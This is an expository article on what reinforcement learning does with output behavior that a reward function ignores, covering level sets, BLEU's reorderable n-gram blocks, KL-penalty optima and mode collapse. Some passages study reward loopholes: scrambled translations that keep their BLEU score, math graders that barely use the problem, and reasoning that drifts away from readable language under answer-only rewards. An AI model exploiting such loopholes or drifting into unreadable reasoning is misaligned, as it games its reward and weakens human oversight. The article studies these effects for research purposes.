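# What Optimization Does With Behavior a Reward Function Ignores

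## What a reward ignores, and what that leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After first training a large language model on text, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write working code. No scoring rule covers everything about an output. Two answers can differ in wording, length, layout or the reasoning that led to them and still receive the same score, so the score doesn't lead the algorithm to favor either one. Researchers disagree about how training affects the behavior that a score ignores. The disagreement matters because scores leave out some things people care about, such as whether they can follow a model's reasoning.

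### Terms, and a courier as an example

The model in training is the policy. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution: for each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. The reward function r(x, y) is the rule that turns an output into a number. It may be a metric that compares the output with a reference text, a program that checks a final answer, or a reward model, i.e. a neural network that has learned to score outputs from data, usually from human comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, describe the usual recipe. The network sees pairs of outputs to one prompt, with a label for the better one, and learns scores such that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

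exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

Under this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two scores matters, and equal scores mean an even chance for either output.

Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers one euro for each parcel that reaches the right address before noon. The policy is what a driver tends to do on a given morning with a given load. The pay rule is the reward function. If the firm replaced that rule with software that had learned from past complaints and compliments to predict customer satisfaction, the software would be a reward model. The firm's true objective is customers who come back. Punctual parcels are a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to count. The pay rule ignores the route, the order in which the driver loads the van, and whether the driver hands a parcel over or throws it across the fence.

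An invariance of a reward function is a change to the output or the prompt that leaves the reward the same. In symbols, a transformation T of outputs is an invariance if r(x, T(y)) = r(x, y) for every y. The level set of an output is the set of all outputs to the same prompt that receive the same reward. If every way of delivering forty parcels before noon earns forty euros, all those ways belong to the same level set. An unconstrained direction is any way outputs can vary without leaving their level set. Applying an invariance T keeps each output in its level set, but a level set may also contain outputs that share only their score, such as two essays on different subjects that both get a 7.

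### Why expected reward depends on only one part of the policy

Each output belongs to exactly one level set. Write L for the level set that contains y. The probability of y is then a product of two factors:

π(y | x) = π(L | x) × π(y | L, x)

The first factor is the probability that the policy produces something in L. The second describes how the policy divides that probability among the members of L.

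Training of this kind aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all outputs. Group the sum by level set. All members of L have the same reward, r_L, so it comes out in front:

expected reward = Σ_L r_L × π(L | x) × Σ_{y in L} π(y | L, x)

The probabilities within a level set add up to one, so the inner sum equals one and the expected reward reduces to Σ_L r_L × π(L | x). The second factor no longer appears, so a policy can redistribute probability within each level set in any way without changing its expected reward.

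One prompt in Malik and colleagues' benchmark is "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose each of the seven right answers earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A policy that answers correctly nine times in ten has an expected reward of 0.9, whether it spreads that probability evenly over the seven colors, at about 0.13 each, or says "red" every time it is right. In general, if a prompt has n possible outputs and the reward function gives them m different scores, the policy has n − 1 degrees of freedom on that prompt. Expected reward depends on m − 1 of them and not on the other n − m. A checker that marks answers right or wrong has m = 2, so expected reward on a prompt depends only on the probability of being right, however many outputs there are.

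Such checkers are now common. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model usually writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer, and a program marks the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, express the expected reward of such a model as the probability of the correct answer, summed over every reasoning text that might precede it. They prove that a series of models whose expected reward never falls can end up arbitrarily far from human language. The theorem allows any such series, including ones that no real training algorithm would follow, so it establishes what the reward permits but does not predict what will happen in a particular run.

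A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, and the answer depends on that reasoning. A reward that scores only the answer therefore still penalizes reasoning that leads to a wrong one. It leaves open how the model divides its probability among transcripts that end in the correct answer.

Something other than the reward has to determine the second factor. It could be the model's initial habits, the details of the algorithm, chance, or an added term such as a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its distribution away from the starting model's. The algebra also allows the second factor to change during training. A neural network produces all its outputs from one set of weights, so an update that makes right answers more likely will generally shift the balance among them too.

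### BLEU: a level set that can be counted

BLEU, a metric for machine translation from 2002, offers the rare chance to count part of a level set by hand. It compares a translation with one or more human reference translations by way of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens (words or punctuation marks). For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference, with a cap so that mere repetition earns nothing extra. The score combines the four precisions and a brevity penalty BP:

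BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) in BLEU is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the closest reference. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference. The BLEU formula does not account for where in the sentence a matching n-gram appears.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) uses an example sentence from a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. The four reference translations describe a man named Orejuela who looked calm on his way to a plane for Miami. The machine translation starts with "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends with ", which will to Miami, Florida." It has 18 tokens. The references contain 15 of those tokens, 10 of the 17 adjacent pairs, 5 of the 16 triples and 3 of the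 15 runs of four, so the precisions are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20. One of the references also has 18 tokens, so no brevity penalty applies, and the sentence alone has a BLEU score of about 0.42.

Seven adjacent pairs match nothing in the references. Cuts at those seven places divide the sentence into eight blocks, among them "he was", "to the American plane" and a lone comma. Every matching n-gram lies inside a single block, because a match that ran across a cut would contain a pair that does not match. The blocks can therefore change places without the loss of a single match. For a sentence of k tokens with b matching pairs, k − 1 − b pairs fail to match, the cuts leave k − b blocks, and the blocks can stand in (k − b)! orders. Here that is (18 − 10)! = 8! = 40,320. One of them reads:

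> taken which will to Miami, Florida. he was, when to the American plane Appeared calm

This string has exactly the same BLEU score as the machine's original sentence.

As Callison-Burch and colleagues note, the formula needs a small correction, because a new order can create a match by accident and raise the score. In this sentence, three joints between blocks do so. One reference contains "was to", and the block ending in "was" can form that match with either of two blocks that begin with "to". The third joint forms "plane which", found in another reference. The 13,680 orders with at least one of these joints score higher, and the other 26,640 keep exactly the original score.

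Reordering is only one way to change a translation without changing its score. The words "when" and "taken" occur in no reference, so any other words absent from the references could replace them without lowering the score; Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest "black" and "helicopters". A writer could also pick different fragments from the references, as long as the number of matches of each length stayed the same. For some sentences from the system that came second on BLEU in the 2005 evaluation, the number of possible orders exceeds 10^73, which requires about 55 blocks. The number of orders falls as translations get better, until every adjacent pair matches and only one block, and so one order, remains.

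This matters because people don't find equal-scoring translations equally good. In the Arabic-to-English part of the 2005 evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare its translation of one sentence with that of the system ranked second on BLEU. The two have similar numbers of matching n-grams. For lengths one to four, the judges' top-ranked system has 24, 19, 15 and 12, and the other has 27, 20, 15 and 10. But when two judges rated how much of the meaning each translation kept, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the top-ranked system's version a 5 and a 4 and the other a 3 and a 2.

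English speakers who knew no Arabic produced the winning entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic, similar in design, and mostly tuned on BLEU itself. BLEU agreed well with the human scores for meaning when the winning entry was excluded (R² = 0.87), but very little when it was included (R² = 0.14). BLEU can also fail when no person edits the translations. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a fully automatic translator built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system whose training data they had deliberately limited until its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The metric can therefore track quality among similar systems and still fail between systems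 that occupy different parts of its level sets.

That evidence concerns BLEU as a metric and leaves open what a model does when BLEU is the reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained modern language models on that reward using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several outputs to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 achieved by training with a learned reward model. Two annotators, both co-authors who did not know which model had written which output, judged the outputs from BLEU training about as good as those from reward-model training. The models could have scrambled their word order without losing reward, but they continued to write readable prose.

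The models' opening words did change, although the reward barely depended on them either. After training, 27% of responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 52% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B began with "Certainly!". The models rarely used the word before training, and it occurs in fewer than 1% of the reference texts. A word that matches nothing in the reference slightly lowers BLEU's precisions, so adding one to a full-length response does not raise the reward. Chang and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that GRPO amplified a faint tendency from the models' earlier training, but they did not test this.

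### Harmless, harmful and unchecked

An invariance in a reward can do damage only if the true objective doesn't share it. The courier firm doesn't care in what order a driver loads the van, so its pay rule can safely ignore the order. Similarly, when a prompt asks for any color of the rainbow, a reward model should score the correct colors equally. Malik and colleagues treat the lack of such an invariance as a defect. Using 102 prompts with several right answers each, they test whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" well above "green" would train a policy to say "red" for no good reason. The reward models with the best overall results scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part of the benchmark, so even strong reward models still give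 arbitrarily different scores to equally good answers.

This sort of harmlessness applies only to answers considered one at a time. Someone who asks for ten color schemes or story ideas wants them to vary, so a policy that always gives the same acceptable answer fails that person.

The parcel across the fence is a harmful case because the pay is the same but the customer is lost. BLEU's scrambled sentences are another, since no reader would accept them in place of the original.

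Often, however, nobody has checked what a reward ignores, and a learned reward model comes without a list of its invariances. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the problem changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution. When a reward model picked the best of 16 attempted solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the problem in view and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the solver on its own. Changing the numbers in the problem affected the scores much more than removing the problem altogether. These reward models seem to have detected mismatches between problem and solution but otherwise made little use of the problem. The designers of a mathematics grader probably wouldn't want its scores to change so little when the problem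 is removed.

### Exact and approximate invariance

Deleting the problem changed the scores slightly, so the invariance was approximate. With an exact invariance, the scores would be identical with and without the problem. This difference affects what training can do.

Exact ties are frequent, and many come from coarse scales rather than from anyone's design. Developers often use a language model as a judge to score outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines a judge that scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and when the judge scored four candidates, two or more almost always shared the top score. Asking the same judge directly which of two responses was better led to better choices, so the scale had lost differences that the judge could detect. Benchmarks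 treat a tie as an absence of information. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark and reward model for research ideas, awards half a point for a tied pair, the same as a coin flip would earn on average.

Such ties also occur during training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts them over the first 80 training steps for two small models, with two different judges, on questions in medicine and science. Depending on the set-up, between 26% and 64% of response pairs tied, and in 3% to 34% of groups every response got the same reward. GRPO computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, so when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, even if the responses differ in quality.

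A reward can also ignore some changes only approximately. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) train an image generator with a reward that compares images after an encoder has compressed each one from D numbers to a much smaller number d. They prove that at any image there are at least D − d independent directions in which a small change leaves the reward the same to first order, meaning that the change in reward shrinks faster than the change in the image. For example, a color image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, so an encoder that returned 512 would leave at least 11,776 such directions. Small changes in these directions barely affect the reward, but large ones may lower it. Tighkhorshid and colleagues expect the policy to drift along these directions once the reward has stopped improving elsewhere, but they note that their proof concerns the reward and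 not the optimizer.

When two outputs tie exactly, no amount of training on the reward alone gives a reason to favor one. When they nearly tie, strong optimization can turn a trivial gap into a complete preference. If two outputs score 1.000 and 1.001, the policy with the highest expected reward always produces the second. If the first score rises by 0.002, the best policy always produces the first. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that as the reward function changes, the best attainable value changes smoothly, but the best policy can jump wherever several outputs tie or nearly tie. The paper also proves that an entropy bonus, which favors randomness, removes the jump. For a single choice with a bonus of weight α, the best policy makes the higher-scoring output exp(difference / α) times as likely as the other. With a difference of 0.001, that factor is 1.01 when α is 0.1,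 so the policy is nearly indifferent, and about 22,000 when α is 0.0001, so it almost always produces the higher-scoring output.

### A similar phrase for a different problem

In a separate line of research, invariance concerns changes to the reward function itself. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies the same. One such change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value. Over any course of action, the added terms cancel except for a contribution fixed by the starting state, so the optimal policies don't change.

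Skalse and colleagues study how to infer rewards from behavior. If two reward functions produce the same expert behavior, observing the expert can't show which one the expert had in mind, though this often does no harm because either one leads back to the same behavior. In this section, the reward stays fixed and the outputs vary. Doubling a courier firm's pay per parcel doesn't change the best way to earn it, which is the kind of invariance Skalse and colleagues study. The level sets in this section instead group outputs that earn the same reward, such as throwing a parcel and handing it over when the driver is paid the same for both. Both problems involve ties between actions. To recover as much as possible about a reward from an optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues need a policy that takes every optimal action at least some of the time, because one that had settled on a single action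 among several tied ones would hide the tie.

### Five views of what training does

On one view, behavior that the reward ignores stays roughly the same, because nothing pushes it to change and much of the training setup keeps the model near its starting point.

Another view is that training concentrates the policy on a few of the equally rewarded outputs, or lets it drift among them, even though the reward favors none of them.

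Some economists and AI researchers argue that ignored qualities get traded away, because they compete with rewarded ones for effort, space or time.

Another view is that the danger lies in the scorer, which hides errors when it gives different things the same score. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which a change that should not matter alters the score.

The last is that the outcome is arbitrary, because many different models satisfy the training and test criteria equally well and accidents such as the random seed determine which one training produces.

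## The case that unrewarded behavior stays as it was

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already produces some wordings, lengths and lines of reasoning more often than others. On one view, training preserves those proportions among outputs that receive the same reward. The reward alone can't guarantee this, but the argument becomes exact when developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective if those proportions change.

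### The KL penalty and its optimum

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the policy π and the reference policy π_ref, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The prompt x stays the same throughout, so these formulas leave it out. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Developers multiply it by a coefficient β and subtract it from the expected reward, so training aims to maximize

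J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the best policy, write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and gather everything under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its sum over all outputs, Z, need not be 1. Dividing by Z turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

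J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the last term, which is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Dividing π* for one output by π* for another cancels Z:

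π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the outputs keep exactly the ratio they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. Two paraphrase the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0. With β = 0.5, the weights of the right answers grow by a factor of e², about 7.39. The four weights become 2.22, 0.74, 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing each by their sum, 3.56, gives the optimal probabilities.

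| Output | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, paraphrase A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Right, paraphrase B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, C | 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.13 | under 0.001 |
| Wrong, D | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |

The paraphrases stay at 3 to 1 in every column, and so do the wrong answers.

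The chain rule for KL divergence shows why. It splits the divergence into a part between level sets and a part within them:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_L π(L) log(π(L) / π_ref(L)) + Σ_L π(L) KL(π(· | L) ‖ π_ref(· | L))

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) uses the two-set version to analyze training on demonstrations, but the identity holds for any two distributions. Expected reward depends only on the totals π(L), so the second sum can only lower J. A policy can always bring that sum to zero without losing reward by copying the reference proportions inside each level set. At β = 0.5, the optimum in the table has J = 0.63. Moving all the right-answer probability onto paraphrase A leaves the expected reward at 0.83 but lowers J to 0.51, while splitting it evenly between A and B lowers J to 0.57.

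Whether unrewarded behavior stays as it was depends on the reference policy. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so at its optimum, outputs with equal reward have equal probability, whatever their original probabilities were.

### What the starting model decides

With an exact penalty, earlier training determines whatever the reward leaves open. This can be protective, since a model that almost never scrambles its words is unlikely to start, even under a metric like BLEU that permits scrambling. But it also preserves bad habits. If a courier used to throw one in four on-time parcels over the fence, the best anchored policy still throws one in four.

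The formula preserves proportions among outputs with the same reward, but overall frequencies can still change. Suppose 80% of a model's right answers are long but only 40% of its wrong ones are, and that it is right 40% of the time. Long answers then make up 56% of its output. If training raises accuracy to 83%, as in the table at β = 0.5, their share rises to 73%, although the reward ignores length and the proportions among right answers haven't changed. An observer who counted only long answers might conclude that the reward favored length. To test whether unrewarded behavior has changed, researchers have to compare outputs with the same reward.

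### The same formula as bad news

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same optimum and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Even if training solved the problem perfectly, the high-reward outputs would often not all have high probability.

One obstacle is that a weak penalty, like a weak entropy bonus, magnifies small differences in reward. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two outputs more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, if both started out equally likely. The other obstacle is that a right answer the starting model rarely gives remains rare compared with an equally rewarded common one, and lowering β doesn't help. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one right answer started out 15 times as likely as another and was still 15 times as likely after training. They also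 show that reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) doesn't change this. The optimum is then βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one, so answers with equal rewards still keep their starting ratio.

Their remedy is to change the reward. They pick a good output z that the reference policy produces often, and give every other good output y a reward of

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

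In the four-output example, paraphrase B would earn about 1.55 instead of 1, and at β = 0.5 both paraphrases would end up with a probability of 0.44. The bonus offsets A's higher probability in the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this made the outputs of language models and molecule-design models better and more varied.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) also relies on a KL penalty, along with an entropy bonus, to prevent collapse. It trains one model to write subtly flawed reasoning steps and another to catch them. The formula partly supports this reliance, since exp(r/β) is never zero and every output the reference can produce therefore keeps some probability, but a probability of 10^−43 is zero in practice.

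When all right answers get exactly the same reward, "collapse" is a slightly misleading word for what GX-Chen and colleagues describe. The optimum is as varied among right answers as the starting model was, so any narrowness there comes from the starting model. If a trained model's right answers are less varied than that, the cause must be some way in which training departs from the formula, since an exact KL penalty can't produce this result.

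### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point even when β is zero. They study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended on success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. They also trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning, on worked examples from other sources. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost far more.

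If we sample outputs from a policy π and throw away the wrong ones, each remaining output y has probability π(y) / π(S), where S is the set of right answers. The ratios between the probabilities of right answers therefore stay the same. Of all the distributions that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from π. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of filtering and refitting lead to the always-right policy closest to the starting model. The proof requires each refit to be exact or nearly so, and the family of policies to have a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack. They acknowledge that real training may therefore miss the closest policy.

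In one test of this idea, a small network saw a handwritten digit and succeeded if it named any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 had five right answers. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting was measured as the loss of that ability. Reinforcement learning on parity damaged it less than supervised fine-tuning with arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Across methods, the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the parity task, predicted forgetting almost perfectly (R² = 0.96). In language models the link was weaker but still strong (R² = 0.71).

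Another comparison indicates that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from its own samples. On the science questions, training only on the model's own right answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also uses wrong ones. Training on right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

By the chain rule, the divergence within level sets can't exceed the total, so a model that stays close to its starting point overall can change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs only slightly. This makes *RL's Razor* the best evidence for stability without a penalty, though the evidence is relative, since it shows that reinforcement learning moved the models less than supervised fine-tuning did. In the parity task, reinforcement learning also seems not to have found the closest successful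 policy. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels that kept the starting network's proportions among the right digits, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The labels should have had little advantage if reinforcement learning had already found the closest policy.

The distance also doesn't stay near zero in larger runs. Lambert shows a GRPO run, which he considers healthy, on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0. Over about a million sampled outputs, the reward rises, while the KL divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates.

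### Weak penalties and none

The formula for π* needs a β above zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes what happens as β approaches zero when the reward is 0 or 1. The optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to 1. In the four-output example, the filtered model gives the paraphrases probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. When β is exactly zero, all policies that are always right tie, and only a penalty, however small, breaks the tie in favor of the filtered model.

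In practice, a very small KL penalty only weakly favors one equally rewarded behavior over another. Suppose a model matches the filtered model and then shifts all its probability to paraphrase A. Its KL divergence rises by log(4/3), or about 0.29. At β = 0.001, the value used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, this reduces the objective by about 0.0003 units of reward. The shift would therefore improve the objective if it also raised accuracy by more than 0.03 percentage points. Collapse onto a single long text would incur a larger penalty, because any one long text is improbable under the reference model, but the penalty per unit of divergence would be just as small.

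Many developers leave the penalty out. DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, omits it, and according to Lambert, so do the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In his team's work on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final version used β = 0.

The formula suggests how a penalty can limit what a model learns. At β = 0.1, the optimum solves a problem more than 99.9% of the time if the starting model solves it 10% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the starting model solves it one time in a million. The penalty that holds tied answers in place also holds back right answers that the starting model hardly ever finds, which are the ones developers most want from reinforcement learning. For runs with β = 0, the formula guarantees nothing, and the case for stability rests on findings like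 those of Shenfeld and colleagues.

### When the model can't represent the optimum

The derivation of π* also allows the policy to be any distribution, but a real policy is limited to those its network can express. Dymetman argues that, because of this limit, a weak penalty can cause collapse. The difference in J between any two policies is the difference in accuracy minus β times the difference in KL divergence, so accuracy dominates when β is small. A language model can easily become accurate by memorizing one right answer token by token, but reproducing the filtered model may require it to coordinate choices across the whole text. For some simple starting models and checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can reproduce it exactly. If the network can't express the filtered model, the most accurate policy it can express may be very narrow.

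His experiment is small enough to compute exactly. The possible outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences qualify, and the starting model is right about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the third token based on the second but not the first, so it can't directly make the first and third match. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output consisted of the sequences 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%. The filtered model would have given about 49% of its probability to the six right sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

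Dymetman points out that the same restricted policy could have come much closer to the filtered model, but it would have lost accuracy. The restricted policy that best covers the filtered model's outputs, as measured by forward KL, is right only about 39% of the time. A policy restricted in this way cannot be both accurate and varied, so a reward for accuracy leads training to favor accuracy over variety. In real training the policy is less restricted relative to its reference, because the two normally have the same architecture.

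In a second version of the experiment, the policy could see both earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model. Gradient ascent from the starting model still collapsed when β was small, which is a more serious problem for the view that unrewarded behavior stays as it was. The steep early gains in accuracy drove the policy toward a single sequence before the penalty could restore the balance. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the outcome depended on the path the optimization took. This is consistent with the theorem in *RL's Razor*, because the theorem assumes a nearly complete refit at every round and gradient ascent takes partial steps. Since language models are also trained in partial steps, the toy result is a reason to doubt that they reach the optimum, though it can't show how far they miss it.

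### Penalties in practice

No program can sum over every possible text, so training software estimates the KL divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that a correct estimate of the divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction. They study two estimators that are both right on average. K1 adds up log(π/π_ref) over the sampled tokens. To reduce noise, K3 replaces each term with ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. But an optimizer follows the gradient, which depends on whether the programmer subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes directly.

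With fresh samples from the current policy, only K1 in the reward gives the gradient of the intended penalty. K1 in the loss has a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference, however large β is. A developer who uses it could report a KL penalty and in effect have none. GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss, which acts like a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), applied token by token. GX-Chen and colleagues' result about ties is for a forward penalty on whole outputs, so it may not hold for this token-level version.

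Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and K1 in the loss was often unstable. The other two set-ups trained stably. With the 7-billion-parameter model and β = 0.05, K1 in the reward achieved relative gains over GRPO's usual choice of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. These tests measured accuracy, so they show that the form of the penalty matters, but not which form best preserves the balance among right answers.

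In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how well a penalty anchors a model to its reference. They trained a mathematics model with DAPO until its score on a competition benchmark peaked, made that version the reference, and continued training with penalties of different strengths (β). With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed a fall in the score. With β at 1, the score neither fell nor improved. A second estimator, which had a correct gradient, produced the same pattern, so a faulty estimate probably wasn't the cause.

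A stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), but KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly. The second is much more sensitive to outputs the policy has abandoned. For example, if a filtered model gives paraphrases A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and a policy produces B only once in a million times, the policy's usual divergence from the filtered model is about 0.29, while the reverse divergence is about 2.9. Huang and colleagues infer that their models had dropped solutions that the reference still produced. The inference is plausible, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) also rises when a model stops producing the reference's wrong answers, so it doesn't isolate changes among equally rewarded answers.

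Researchers disagree about whether a different divergence would help. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the field has neglected alternatives to the usual KL penalty, and Dymetman cites its finding that these alternatives improve both first-attempt success and the chance of at least one success in several attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the direction of the divergence matters less than the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Their claim is about the optimum, though, and the models in the experiments may be some way from it. Huang and colleagues instead added a correct answer sampled from the reference model to every group of outputs during training. This regularly reinforced solutions the model might otherwise have stopped producing, and its benchmark score no longer collapsed.

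## The case that training concentrates or drifts among equal answers

Training may change the relative probability of two answers even when they earn the same reward. The path an algorithm takes to high reward can shift probability from one answer to the other, and so can the limited number of samples it uses to estimate each step.

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. In one, the more likely of two tied answers gains probability on average because training reinforces it more often. In the other, neither gains on average, but chance eliminates answers until few are left.

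### Why the likelier answer gains

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the systematic gain for the simplest kind of policy. It has one adjustable score, or logit, z_i for each output, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising z_i slightly makes p_i grow at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and every other p_k shrink at the rate p_i p_k. The expected reward, Σ_k p_k r_k, therefore rises at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), or p_i a_i, where r̄ is the average reward and a_i the output's advantage. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this slope, so with very small steps

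dz_i/dt = p_i a_i

where t is training time. The logarithm of p_i/p_j is just z_i − z_j, because the two probabilities have the same denominator. It follows that

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If the two outputs earn the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a(p_i − p_j). If that reward is above average, this is positive whenever output i is more likely than output j.

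In the four-output example from the previous section, paraphrases A and B of the right answer start with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and the wrong answers C and D start with 0.45 and 0.15. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.6. The policy samples A three times as often as B, so A's logit rises three times as fast. The log of the ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.12, so the ratio starts to rise by about 12% per unit of training time. The wrong answers have a negative advantage, so the logit of C, the likelier one, falls faster than that of D, and training evens out the wrong answers while it concentrates the right ones.

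### How far the gain goes

For tied right answers, the ratio grows more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues report. They also conclude that collapse is inevitable. With rewards of 0 and 1, a right answer's advantage is one minus the success rate, so it shrinks as the policy improves. The equations have an exact solution in this case because exp(−z) falls at the same rate for every right answer and rises at the same rate for every wrong one. The four-output example then develops as follows.

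| Success rate | Advantage of a right answer | Ratio of A to B | Growth rate of the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 55 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 | 0.001 |

The ratio grows more slowly than exponentially, since exponential growth would multiply it by the same factor in every unit of time. The policy takes about ten times as long to reach 99.9% success as to reach 99%, and the ratio grows less than fivefold in between. In the long run it grows as t^(2/3), so multiplying it by ten takes about 32 times the training.

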